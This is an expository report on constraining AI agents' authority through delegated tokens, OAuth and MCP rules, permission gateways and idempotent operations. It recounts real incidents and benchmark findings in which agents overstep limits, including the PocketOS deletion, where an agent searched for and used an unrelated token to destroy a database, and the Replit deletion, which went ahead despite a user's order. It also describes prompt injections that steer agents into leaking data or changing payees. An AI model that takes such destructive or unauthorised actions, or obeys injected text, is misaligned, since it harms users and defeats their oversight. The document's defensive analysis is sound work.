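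Capabilities solve this only if ordinary code decides which one to use. Hardy's compiler was fixed code, so its programmers could decide once which capability it would use for each operation. If an agent's harness gives the model one capability to pay S-118 at the account on file and another to pay a new account, the model chooses between them after reading the email, so the attacker can influence the choice.

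### Borrowed sessions, service accounts and delegated tokens

A company can give an agent authority in three ways. The easiest is to let it borrow the user's logged-in session. In its published instructions, the cloud hosting company Railway tells coding agents in a user's terminal to use the session of its command-line program. At login, that program requests administrator access to workspaces and projects. An agent with a borrowed session has all of the user's rights and no others, and the service's log shows only the user.

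A service account belongs to the agent. The log identifies the agent, and the company can cancel the account without locking anyone out. But if several people use the agent, its account needs every permission that any of their tasks requires. A trainee who may look up orders but not pay for them can ask the agent to pay, and the bank receives a valid request from an account with payment rights. This repeats Hardy's incident without any hostile email. The harness can check the trainee's rights first, but the bank cannot repeat the check.

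With a delegated token, the agent acts for a particular user and holds less authority than either the user or the agent's own account. If *P* stands for a set of permitted calls, the rule is:

*P*(token) ⊆ *P*(user) ∩ *P*(agent) ∩ *P*(task)

Suppose the clerk may pay up to 10,000 euros and edit supplier records, while the agent's account may pay up to 5,000 euros and read orders. The permissions they share allow payments of up to 5,000 euros but no editing. The task's limits, set by methods like those in the previous section, narrow this to one payment of 4,200 euros to S-118. If the trainee makes the request instead, the shared permissions allow no payments.

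| | Borrowed session | Service account | Delegated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority available | Everything the user may do | Everything the agent's users need | One task |
| Identity in the bank's log | User | Agent | User and agent |
| A trainee requests a payment | Bank refuses | Bank pays | Issuer refuses the token |
| An email supplies a new account number | Bank pays if the user may | Bank pays if the agent may | Bank refuses unless the token names that account |

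### One token for 4,200 euros

An ordinary OAuth scope, such as `payments:initiate`, permits an operation without fixing the amount, payee or purpose, so it cannot produce the last column. A bank could invent a scope such as `pay:S-118:4200`, but every client and issuer would then have to support the bank's private format.

Two extensions to OAuth supply most of what is missing. The first is token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardised as RFC 8693 and which lets software trade one token for another. The harness presents the clerk's token as the subject and the agent's token as the actor, and requests a new token that has a smaller scope and works for only one service. The issuer can then return a token that identifies both the clerk and the agent. But the standard doesn't require the issuer to reduce the scope, and it also permits impersonation, where the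 new token identifies only the clerk. If a company chooses impersonation, its log attributes the agent's actions to the clerk, as it does when the agent borrows the clerk's session.

The other extension, IETF's *RFC 9396*, adds a structured field called `authorization_details`. Its main example is a bank transfer of 123.50 euros to a named merchant at a given account. An issuer that supports both extensions could produce this token for the invoice agent:

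```json
{"iss": "company-login",
 "aud": "bank-payments",
 "sub": "clerk-17",
 "act": {"sub": "invoice-agent"},
 "iat": 1796374800,
 "exp": 1796375100,
 "authorization_details": [{
   "type": "payment_initiation",
   "actions": ["initiate"],
   "instructedAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "4200.00"},
   "creditorName": "Supplier S-118",
   "creditorAccount": {"iban": "DE02100100109307118603"},
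   "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "INV-2071"}]}
```

The company and the bank would use it as follows.

1. The clerk signs in and asks the agent to pay INV-2071.
2. Ordinary code finds the matching order and takes the amount from it. It takes the account number from the supplier database.
3. The harness sends these details to the issuer with the clerk's token and the agent's token.
4. The issuer confirms that the clerk may make this payment and that the agent may act for the clerk. It signs a token that expires after 300 seconds.
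5. The harness attaches the token to `pay_invoice`. The bank verifies the signature and compares the amount and the account in the request with those in the token.

The bank would refuse a payment of 42,000 euros, or one to a stranger's account, but only if it compares the request with the token's details in step 5. A detailed token gives no protection at a service that reads only the scope. The source of the details matters just as much. If the harness copied the account number from the supplier's email in step 2, the issuer would sign a token that authorises a payment to the attacker.

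| What the company wants to fix | OAuth scope | Token exchange | Detailed request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operation | Yes | Through the scope | Yes |
| The service that may accept the token | Not reliably | Yes | Yes |
| The user and the agent | No | Yes | No |
| The amount and the payee | Only in a private format | No | Yes |
| The purpose | No | No | Only as a label |

None of these mechanisms handles purpose well. The bank can print "INV-2071" on a statement, but it cannot find out whether the company owes the money. Surapani and colleagues distinguish a record of who passed authority to whom from one of where information came from, and argue that each decision needs both. The example token contains the delegation record in `sub` and `act`, but no field shows whether the account number came from the database or from an email. These fields also don't make the token single-use, so a retry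 within the 300 seconds could pay the supplier twice.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Few agents could get such a token through MCP alone. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), which sets out the current rules, lists neither token exchange nor detailed requests among the standards it builds on. It also makes authorisation optional and covers only servers that a client reaches over the web. A server that runs on the user's machine and communicates through standard input and output is supposed to take credentials from the environment, which in practice means whatever tokens the user has stored there.

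For web servers, the client must specify which server it wants a token for, and the server must reject any token issued for another. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from forwarding the client's token to another service. If an accounting server calls the bank, it must get a separate token from the bank's issuer. A thief who steals a token for the accounting server therefore cannot use it at the bank. But the separate token may identify only the accounting server, so the bank again may not know which clerk made the request.

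Under the rules, a server should refuse a call made without a token and list the scopes the call needs. If a later call needs more, the server should return an `insufficient_scope` error that lists them, and the client requests a new token with both the old and new scopes. A session that begins with reading orders and then makes one payment will therefore normally keep its payment scope afterwards. In Progent, by contrast, permissions can only shrink between approvals. The core rules come closest to limiting an amount by letting a server consider a call's arguments when it decides which scopes to require. For example, it could demand an extra scope for payments above 5,000 euros.

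Under the Model Context Protocol, a client should request every scope a server advertises if the server's first refusal lists none. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this on the grounds that a general-purpose client lacks the information to choose scopes for each service, and that the user can decide on the consent screen. This defence is weak because the same document warns that broad tokens do more damage when stolen and that long permission lists make users decline. The fallback would be harmless if servers advertised only a minimal set of scopes, as they are meant to, but the document lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake.

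The MCP documents use "confused deputy" for an attack on proxy servers, which connect many clients to an outside service under one shared identity. When a user first approves the proxy, the outside service stores a cookie recording the approval. An attacker then registers a client with the proxy and sends the user a link. When the user opens it, the service finds the cookie and skips its consent screen, and the proxy sends the attacker's client a code that the attacker can exchange for access. The proxy can prevent this by asking the user to approve each new client before contacting the service. This does not prevent prompt injection, where the user has approved the client and the attacker controls only some of the text that the client reads.

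Detailed requests would be hard to add for general-purpose agents, because a harness has no standard way to determine which fields an unfamiliar bank requires. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026), a draft, proposes that services publish a machine-readable description of the fields and, when they refuse a request, return the details the client should have asked for. This matters less for accounts payable, because the company deals with few banks and a developer can specify the format for each one.

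### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway, and searched for a token that would let it. It found one in a file unrelated to the task and sent a single `volumeDelete` request, which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

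Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains. In his post, he says that every Railway token had full authority, with no limits by operation, environment or resource. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says that this token had account scope, the broadest kind, and that narrower kinds existed. He concedes that Railway's token page did not make the choice obvious.

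Railway's *Public API* documentation suggests that each was partly right. An account token works across everything the user can reach, a workspace token is limited to one workspace, and a project token is limited to one environment in one project. Crane was wrong that no token could be confined to an environment. But none of the three types is limited to particular operations, so he could not have created a token that only managed domains.

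A project token for staging would have stopped the deletion, since it could not have reached the production volume, but it might not have been enough for Crane's work on the custom domains. If those domains belonged to the live service, even the narrowest token for the work had to cover production, and Railway describes no limit that would stop such a token from deleting the database volume there.

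Accounts of the backups conflict mainly because they were written at different times. Crane wrote that Railway kept volume backups in the same volume, that the deletion removed them, and that the newest copy he could recover was three months old. When he posted this, more than 30 hours had passed and Railway had not been able to tell him whether it could restore anything. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, likewise reports that the agent deleted all backups and caused significant data loss.

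Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered all of PocketOS's data. He adds that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Crane, of PocketOS, announced the recovery on Sunday 26 April and said that it took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive became involved. Neither company specifies which set of backups Railway used. The deletion still caused considerable harm. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of, and Crane spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

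The problem resembled ambient authority, because the agent in effect had the authority of every token in any file it could open. It was not a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, since nobody outside PocketOS directed the agent. A narrower token for the staging task would not have helped, because the agent used a different token. PocketOS would have had to keep other credentials out of the agent's reach. A short lifetime for the token it used would not have helped much either if that token was still valid when the agent found it, because the deletion took only nine seconds.

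Reversible deletion would have limited the damage whatever token the agent held. The previous August, Railway (2025) had introduced a 48-hour period for restoring deleted volumes, but it applied to deletions made in the dashboard and not to the API request. Railway began applying it to API deletions a week after the incident (*Changelog #0288*, 2026).

### The Replit deletion and the GitHub leak

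In July 2025, the coding agent of Replit, a software development platform, deleted the live database of an application that the investor Jason Lemkin was building, even though he had told it to make no changes. A credential limited to a separate development database, or read-only access to the live one, would have prevented the deletion. A token confined to Lemkin's project would still have allowed it, because the live database was part of the project. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

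The GitHub case, which the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated in May 2025, is a much clearer example of a confused deputy. An attacker posts an issue (a problem report) in a user's public code repository. The user then asks an agent connected to GitHub's MCP server to look at the open issues. The attacker's issue contains instructions for the agent to read the user's private repositories and publish what it finds in the public one. The agent can do this because it uses the user's token, which gives it access to private repositories that the attacker cannot read.

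A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak. A token that expired within minutes, or that identified both the user and the agent, would not have prevented it if the token still covered every repository. Read-only access would have blocked publication through GitHub, but it would also have stopped the agent from submitting fixes, and the agent might still have leaked the data through another tool.

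### Who decides which tokens to issue

Narrow, short-lived tokens need an issuer that can create all of them, so the company has arguably only moved the risk to the issuer. An attacker who takes over the issuer gains more access than one who finds a single key on a laptop.

The issuer can become a confused deputy too. Suppose the agent may request a token for any payment it considers necessary. Instructions injected into an email can lead it to request one for a payment to the attacker's account, and the issuer, which has authority over all the company's payments, signs the token. Expiry doesn't prevent this, because the agent can use the token immediately. Expiry also doesn't end an agent's access when the software holds a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens without asking the user again. Railway's OAuth access tokens last an hour, but an application with a refresh token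 can keep its access until the user revokes it.

An issuer also has to prevent short-lived authority from being used to create longer-lasting authority. In a Railway support thread, *OAuth deploy flow failing on project token creation*, a developer found that an OAuth token with administrator access to a workspace could not create a project token. The support bot replied that Railway blocks this on purpose, because the project token would still work after the user revoked the application that created it.

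Large companies can move some of these decisions to their identity provider, the system that already manages employees' logins. Descope, which sells identity software, describes an official MCP extension that lets the identity provider control which clients may reach which servers for which users. This gives the company one place to set the rules and withdraw access. These rules don't determine whether the agent should make a particular payment, such as 4,200 euros to S-118 today.

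Moving the decision to the issuer still helps if the issuer is ordinary code that never reads the supplier's email. Its rules can be short enough for a person to check, and it can log every request. But the agent must not be able to control what the issuer signs. For the invoice agent, the harness should send only the clerk's identity and the invoice number, and the issuer should look up the amount and the account number itself.

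## What permission limits prevent, and whether agents would limit themselves

The methods described so far put the limits in code outside the model, such as the harness, a token issuer or the bank's own software. A company could instead tell the model to use no more authority than a task needs and trust it to comply. That would be cheaper to build, and no badly drawn rule would ever block a legitimate payment. The argument against it has three premises:

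1. Text that a model reads can steer it, and it can also make mistakes with no attacker involved.
2. When several tools would do the job, a model does not reliably choose the one with the least authority.
3. A refusal by code outside the model holds whatever the model decides.

If all three are true, limits on an agent should be enforced outside the model, provided that the harm this prevents outweighs its drawbacks. Critics of enforcement have some evidence of those drawbacks.

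Few people dispute that text can steer a model. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites results from Gray Swan's prompt injection arena, where attackers made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Every model complied with some of them, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even at 0.5%, an attacker would need about 200 attempts on average to succeed once, and an email to an invoice mailbox costs almost nothing.

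### Agents with a choice of tools

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents choose tools with lower privileges when those are enough for the task. Each of the 544 scenarios in their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, gives an agent an ordinary request and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher. Any of the six can complete the task alone. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this, because choosing a higher-privilege tool would be sensible if the lower-privilege ones could not do the job.

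In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The lower-privilege tools go through the student's adviser, the registrar or the course software. The higher-privilege tools force the entry as an administrator, write directly to the database or edit a file on the server. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, tried the adviser's system and received a message saying that the system was briefly unreachable and to retry. Instead of retrying, the model forced the entry, which bypassed the enrolment checks.

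That error was deliberate. Every lower-privilege tool fails the first time the agent calls it, with a harmless fault such as a dropped connection, and works the second time. The higher-privilege tools work immediately. The agent has five turns, and Yang and colleagues count a violation if it uses a higher-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege ones.

Six of the eleven models had violations in more than 30% of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after one lower-privilege tool had failed in another 13, and after two had failed in 35 more. The published rates therefore describe agents whose tools repeatedly fail. If no tools had failed, GPT-5.2 would probably have chosen a higher-privilege tool in about 1% of scenarios. But tools in company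 systems do fail, and an invoice agent that has both a narrow payment tool and a general transfer tool could use the general one when the narrow one times out.

Yang and colleagues instructed agents to prefer the least privileged tool and to retry at the same privilege level before going higher. This reduced violations, but less so once tools began to fail. Ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, did not reliably reduce violations. It cut one model's violation rate from 68.8% to 62.5% but raised another's from 50.4% to 60.7%, although both models became much better at refusing harmful tasks. This makes sense because a task such as enrolling a student is not harmful in itself.

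Training models specifically to choose lower-privilege tools worked better. The model first studied worked examples, then practised in a simulator that rewarded it for finishing with lower-privilege tools and penalised early escalation. Violations fell from 64.9% to 27.0% for Qwen3-8B, with little loss of general ability. The simulator used the same pattern of faults as the benchmark, so some of the gain may come from learning that a second attempt always works. Even so, the tendency to choose badly depends partly on the model, and developers can reduce it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 already had a violation rate of 7% or lower in all eight subject areas.

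### Agents that know what the user authorised

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the broader question of whether an agent does only what the user asked when nothing prevents it from doing more. Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, has 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped. Each task lists the actions that would exceed the user's instruction. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. An agent posted the user's sensitive code in a forum reply and then reported the correct fix.

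GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 took unauthorised actions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%, depending on the model, its harness and its reasoning effort. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). The rate was about the same among runs that completed the task (19.1%).

Agents probably overstep less often in everyday work than in the tasks used by Zhang and colleagues, which all derive from known failures and put some pressure on the agent. Their inference that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one is therefore too strong. On the other hand, their count omits any overstepping that a task's list did not foresee.

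In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs when the pressure came from ordinary circumstances and in 17.6% when it came from an injected instruction. A model that ignored every injection would therefore still need limits. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't, though this may only mean that more careful agents also ask more questions.

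Perhaps agents overstep because nobody tells them who is allowed to do what. Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SudoBench*, examined four open-source programs that run agents and found that none gives the model a stable user identity or a list of that user's permissions. They then tested whether supplying this information would help. Their benchmark has 135 pairs of scenarios, and the two scenarios in each pair differ only in authorisation. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to email a client's contact list to someone. The agent should send the list if a verified colleague wrote the memo and refuse if an unverified outsider did. A model passes a pair only if it gets both scenarios right, so a model that always obeys or always refuses scores zero.

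When the software didn't label the source of each text or list the user's permissions, ten models passed 5.8% of pairs on average. These passes were chance variation, because both versions in a pair looked identical to the models. With this information, they passed 49%. They refused 86% of unauthorised requests, up from 40%, but still failed to complete 37% of authorised ones. Sometimes they objected that the material was sensitive ("this is HR data") even though the user had permission to use it.

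Siu and colleagues calculated what would happen if software outside the model blocked every unauthorised call. The average pass rate would rise only to 63%, because such software cannot supply an authorised call that the model failed to make. The benefit varies greatly between models. GPT-5.4 and three others refused at least 98% of unauthorised requests but completed only 33 to 61% of authorised ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorised requests but refused only 32% of unauthorised ones, so it passed 17% of pairs. With perfect blocking it would pass 79%, more than any of the four cautious models. Enforcement therefore lets a company choose a model for how reliably it completes authorised work, a benefit that attack statistics do not measure.

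These runs date from April and May 2026, and a limit of five turns caused some of the failures, so current models may do better. A perfect check would also be hard to build. Software can look up a user's permissions, but in the memo example it would have to identify which text had led the model to write the email.

### What a refusal outside the model stops

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) measures how many attacks fail when the agent lacks the permission the attack needs. seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, with machine-checked proofs that it enforces its access rules correctly. In Alhindi's system, every agent runs in its own compartment, and the kernel blocks any tool call not made through a capability, in Hardy's sense of a reference that also authorises use of the thing it refers to.

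The test used 249 attack cases from the banking and workplace chat parts of AgentDojo, and Alhindi ran each three times. The model saw descriptions of every function throughout, so only its capabilities differed. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time when it held capabilities for all the functions, and 7% of the time when it held only those the user's task needed. The model attempted 2,095 calls to functions it had no capability for, and the kernel refused them all.

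That model was GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in 2024 and which follows injected instructions much more readily than the best current models. The 48% is therefore weak evidence of the danger today. In Alhindi's second test, a script replaced the model and made every call that an attack required, as if the attacker were running code inside the agent. With all the functions available, the script succeeded in 248 of the 249 cases. With only the necessary functions available, the kernel blocked 181 of those 248 attacks, or 73%. This figure does not depend on the model, so it is the better measure of what the limits themselves achieve.

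Both results assume nearly ideal permissions, because Alhindi took each task's permissions from the benchmark's own solution. Noyan's classifier, which had to predict permissions from a description, withheld a needed one in a fifth of tasks. The proofs also do not cover the test version of seL4, which ran on simulated hardware, but this hardly affects the percentages, since any working gateway with the same list would have refused the same calls. A verified kernel is valuable when an attacker targets the enforcement code itself. Alhindi gives the example of OpenAI models that escaped a test environment in July 2026 through a flaw in the only proxy connecting it to the outside.

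Two other systems check more than the function's name. Progent's rules can also restrict a call's arguments. In tests by Shi and colleagues, 39.9% of the attacks in AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, another public set of attacks, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Muruaga's Bounded Agents records what an agent has done in a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination, such as reading confidential files and then sending a message outside the company. It also checks each action against a task description that the user's side fixes in advance.

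Muruaga, like Alhindi, tested the case where the attacker fully controls the model. In each of 609 task-attack combinations, the test software inserted the attacker's call immediately after the agent's first legitimate call.

| System | What it checks | Type of attack | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alhindi's seL4 system | Function | Injected text | 48% | 7% |
| Alhindi's seL4 system | Function | Attacker's code in the agent | 248 of 249 | 67 of 248 |
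| Progent | Function and arguments | Injected text | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Bounded Agents | Combination and task | Inserted call, to steal data or money | 75–100% | 0% |
| Bounded Agents | Combination and task | Inserted call, to destroy data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Bounded Agents | Combination and task | Inserted call, to alter records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The rows use different models, tasks and attackers, so they cannot be used to rank the systems. Muruaga made one fairer comparison by running Progent and Bounded Agents with the same model. No attack succeeded against either system. Progent completed 59.7% of the users' banking tasks and 88.5% of their office tasks, while Bounded Agents completed 58.8% and 86.7%. The choice between them should therefore depend on which rules a company finds easier to write correctly.

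These systems also block some legitimate work. Bounded Agents lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve those actions. Alhindi's limits lowered completion from 68% to 58% when there was no attack, although with only 37 tasks the drop could be due to chance.

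A refusal enforced outside the model also works only if the agent has no other way to perform the action. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, connected an authorisation gateway to two agent programs that still had their built-in tools for files, commands and the web. The model used the built-in tools for the sensitive action and never called the gateway. The PocketOS agent also had another route, through a second token it found in an unrelated file. Kodathala's strongest remedy is to keep every password and key on the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses it cannot log in.

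### Models that already resist the standard attack

Kodathala also provides the best evidence against enforcement. In July 2026 he tested two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, on 20 combinations of a task and an attack from AgentDojo's banking tasks. With no defence, no attack succeeded, and both models completed every task when there was no attack. When he added a rule that payments could go only to known payees, attack success stayed at zero, but the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 100% to 80%. Kodathala concedes that for a model that already resists the attacks, the gateway does more harm than good on these tasks.

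This deserves weight because it comes from the gateway's designer and concerns models far more capable than GPT-4o mini. If the same were true for all attacks and tasks, a company using such a model would lose legitimate payments without any benefit.

But the sample is very small. Even if the 20 cases were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The loss of 20 points came from a single blocked payment, the first to a new payee, which implies only about five clean tasks. In the runs with the gateway, the two models also wrote seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and two password changes, and the gateway refused them.

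Fable 5 resisted the attacks, but it completed none of the users' tasks when an attack was present, with or without the gateway. A company whose agent behaved like this would keep its money, but one hostile email could stop the invoice run, and permission limits would not prevent that.

A company also can't assume that its own model is equally resistant. In a separate test, Kodathala gave 15 models eight attacks based on real incidents and ran each attack five times. Fable 5 refused every time. Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the test, made the dangerous call at least once in four of the eight attacks, and two other models did so in five.

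The kind of attack matters even more than the number of cases. Kodathala used a fixed text that comes with AgentDojo and that developers have had years to study. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites the injected text over six rounds, with only each version's success rate as feedback. Several filters that had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks let through a substantial share of the rewritten ones. Progent remained largely effective, because it refuses a forbidden call however persuasive the email is. *AutoDojo* did not test Fable 5 or Gemini 3 Flash, which might also have resisted the rewritten attacks, but a score of zero against one fixed text is weak evidence that they would.

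Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed more often when the user leaves more of the decision to outside text. The riskiest requests, such as "do everything on my to-do list", leave the action itself open. The invoice agent's normal work matches one of their intermediate examples, a request to pay the bill in a named file, where the user chooses the action but the file supplies the amount and the payee.

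The standard injection tests therefore no longer give much reason to enforce permission limits on the strongest models. Adaptive attacks give a better reason, as does the overstepping that Zhang and colleagues found without any attacker. How much enforcement disrupts work also depends on what happens after a refusal. In Kodathala's test, the refusal was final and the task failed. In accounts payable, a clerk ought to check the first payment to a new payee anyway, so a gateway that sends it to the clerk adds a few minutes.

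### A false invoice and a permitted payment

Every attack that got past Alhindi's limits used only functions that the user's task needed. About half called the payment function with the attacker as the recipient. A rule restricting recipients, of the kind Progent can enforce, would stop most of those.

Permission limits would not stop a company from paying a genuine supplier for goods that never arrived, because an agent that can approve payments can approve the false invoice too. Alhindi's design has one agent approve and another pay, so neither can make a payment alone. But if both agents rely on the same false invoice and run on the same model, the second is unlikely to notice what the first missed. The company needs information that the supplier does not control, such as the warehouse's record of what arrived.

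### Agents that each hold little but together hold too much

A simple guideline for deciding which permissions an agent may hold together is Meta's Rule of Two, from October 2025. In Alhindi's summary, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- it reads untrusted input;
- it can reach private data;
- it can change something or send something out of the system.

An agent with all three gives an attacker a way in, something worth taking and the means to take or misuse it. The invoice agent is such an agent because it has access to emails, orders and payments.

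The natural remedy is to divide the job among several agents, as Alhindi did. An email agent reads the mailbox, an invoice agent compares invoices with the company's records, an approval agent approves payments and a payment agent makes them. A coordinator takes requests from the user and maintains the bank's list of payees. Most of the agents can also write to a shared ledger that records who did what.

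| Agent | Untrusted input | Private data | Can change | Rule of Two alone | Rule of Two in the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Supplier emails | None | Nothing | Keeps | Keeps |
| Invoice | None | Orders and receipts | Ledger | Keeps | Breaks |
| Coordinator | None | Bank status | Payees, ledger, stopping agents | Keeps | Breaks |
| Approval | None | Orders and receipts | Approvals, ledger | Keeps | Breaks |
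| Payment | None | Bank status | Payments, ledger | Keeps | Breaks |

The last column differs because the agents pass text to one another. An instruction in an email can reach the invoice agent, then the coordinator, and it can also reach the payment agent through notes in the ledger. Alhindi's whole-team check finds these routes before the system starts:

1. List the functions that each agent can call.
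2. Draw an arrow from agent *x* to agent *y* if *x* can pass text to *y*, either directly or by writing to a tool that *y* reads.
3. Follow the arrows from every agent that reads untrusted input. Call the set of agents they reach, including the starting ones, *R(U)*.
4. Do the same from every agent that can reach private data, which gives *R(P)*.
5. Report a violation if any agent in both sets, *R(U)* ∩ *R(P)*, can change something or send something out.

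Alhindi then tested the prediction with an email that contained a genuine invoice, a new account number and a note telling any AI assistant to put that number on file. In 23 of 40 runs the note reached the coordinator, and in 7 the coordinator changed the supplier's account. No money went to the attacker, because the team had approved each invoice with the old account before the change, but the next payment to that supplier would have gone to the new account.

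Replacing the email agent with an ordinary program solved this, and no account changed in another 40 runs. The program extracts only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier from each email, so the note never reaches a model. This keeps out hidden instructions, but the supplier still chooses what the four fields contain and can give a false total. The program would also be useless for a team that handles complaints, because that team needs the free text. Such a team has to restrict its agents' access to private data, their power to act or the links between them.

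The check flags any team of agents in which outside text and private data can both reach an agent that acts, which includes most useful teams. Its results are therefore more useful as a list of routes to inspect than as a pass-or-fail test. The check also needs a complete list of permissions. On seL4 it reads the same specification that the kernel enforces, but most companies' permissions are scattered across tokens, files and network settings. A map of PocketOS's agents would probably have omitted the token used to delete its database.

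Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to decide which links matter most. The theory arranges a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, departments at depth 1 and so on. The distance between two actions *a* and *b* is

*d(a, b)* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

where *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and *F* runs from 1 to 2 according to their sensitivity. The security team sets a threshold and examines links between agents whose actions can span at least that distance. Two actions in different departments have a distance of at least 0.5, since only the company as a whole contains both. Two actions within finance have a distance of at most 2 × 0.125 = 0.25. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore catch every link that crosses departments and ignore the route from a supplier's email to the payment agent, which lies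 entirely within finance. Distance in the organisation chart is a poor guide to danger when a single department both receives strangers' letters and pays out the money.

Bounded Agents checks for forbidden combinations of actions while agents are working. An agent can easily evade a rule against reading confidential files and then sending them outside if it first copies the contents into another document, so Muruaga also allows rules about longer sequences. The system blocks only the combinations on its list. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, the success rate of 544 data theft attacks on another benchmark rose from 0 to 39.9%. The system also does not keep an agent's history after a session ends, so an attacker can spread the steps over two sessions. This could happen with the changed supplier account in Alhindi's test if the payee list were altered in one session and an ordinary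 payment were made to the listed account in a later one.

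## Idempotency and what a key guarantees

When the invoice agent's payment request times out, the request may have been lost, or the bank may already have paid the 4,200 euros. The request may also still be in a queue, in which case the bank will pay in a few minutes. The harness should resend only if the request was lost, but the timeout looks the same in all three cases.

An idempotent operation leaves the same state whether it runs once or several times. If the payment were idempotent, the harness could send it again without finding out what happened to the original.

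### The definition in mathematics and in HTTP

In mathematics, a function *f* is idempotent if *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*. Taking the absolute value of −5 gives 5, and taking it again still gives 5. In software, *x* is the state of a system and *f* is an operation on it. Setting the status of INV-2071 to "paid" is idempotent, because doing it again changes nothing. Paying 4,200 euros from an account that holds 50,000 is not, because one payment leaves 45,800 and two leave 41,600.

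IETF's *RFC 9110*, the standard for HTTP, which browsers and most web services use, defines a type of request as idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect on the server as one. This holds for requests that only read, for DELETE, and for PUT, which replaces a record with the version in the request. It does not hold in general for POST, which sends the server data to process by its own rules. Payment services commonly use POST to create a payment.

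The word "intended" makes this definition looser than the mathematical one. The server may log each request separately, and its second response may differ from its first, for example when the record to be deleted is already gone. A developer has to check what else each call does. If `update_supplier` also emails the supplier a notice every time, two identical calls leave the record correct but send two notices.

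Under the standard, a client should not automatically repeat a non-idempotent request unless it knows that the particular operation is in fact idempotent or can detect that the server never applied the original. An idempotency key, an identifier that the client sends with a request, makes the operation idempotent. A client can also use a read-back, a query made after an unclear result, to check whether the original took effect, but this is much less reliable than a key.

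### Read-only, at-most-once, exactly-once and reversible operations

| Property | What it means | Accounts-payable example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The operation changes nothing | `find_order` looks up an order |
| Idempotent | Repeating the operation changes nothing more | Setting INV-2071 to "paid" |
| At-most-once | The effect happens once or not at all | The harness sends a payment and never retries |
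| At-least-once | The effect happens, perhaps several times | The harness resends until the bank responds |
| Exactly-once | The effect happens once, despite faults | The bank receives three copies of a request and pays once |
| Reversible | Someone can restore the earlier state | A clerk restores an archived supplier record |

Every read-only operation is idempotent, but an idempotent operation can do great damage. The `volumeDelete` request that removed PocketOS's database was presumably idempotent, since deleting a volume that no longer exists does nothing further. Some operations that look read-only are also unsafe. RFC 9110 describes websites where fetching an address that ends in "do=delete" deletes a page, so a program that follows every link could delete the site's pages. The standard requires site owners to prevent this, but an agent that fetches web pages depends on them to comply.

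*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) takes the distinction between at-least-once and exactly-once from distributed systems. Accounts payable needs exactly-once, which usually comes from combining two weaker properties: the client resends until it receives a response, and the service ignores repeats.

### "Set the status to paid" and "add a payment"

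Some operations become idempotent if a developer rewords them. "Add a payment of 4,200 euros to the ledger" creates another row each time it runs. An upsert updates the row with a given identifier, or inserts one if none exists. If the agent upserts the ledger row for payment 1 of INV-2071, the ledger contains one such row however many times the agent retries. Rewording does not help with the transfer, because the agent can specify the final state of the company's own ledger but not the supplier's balance at another bank.

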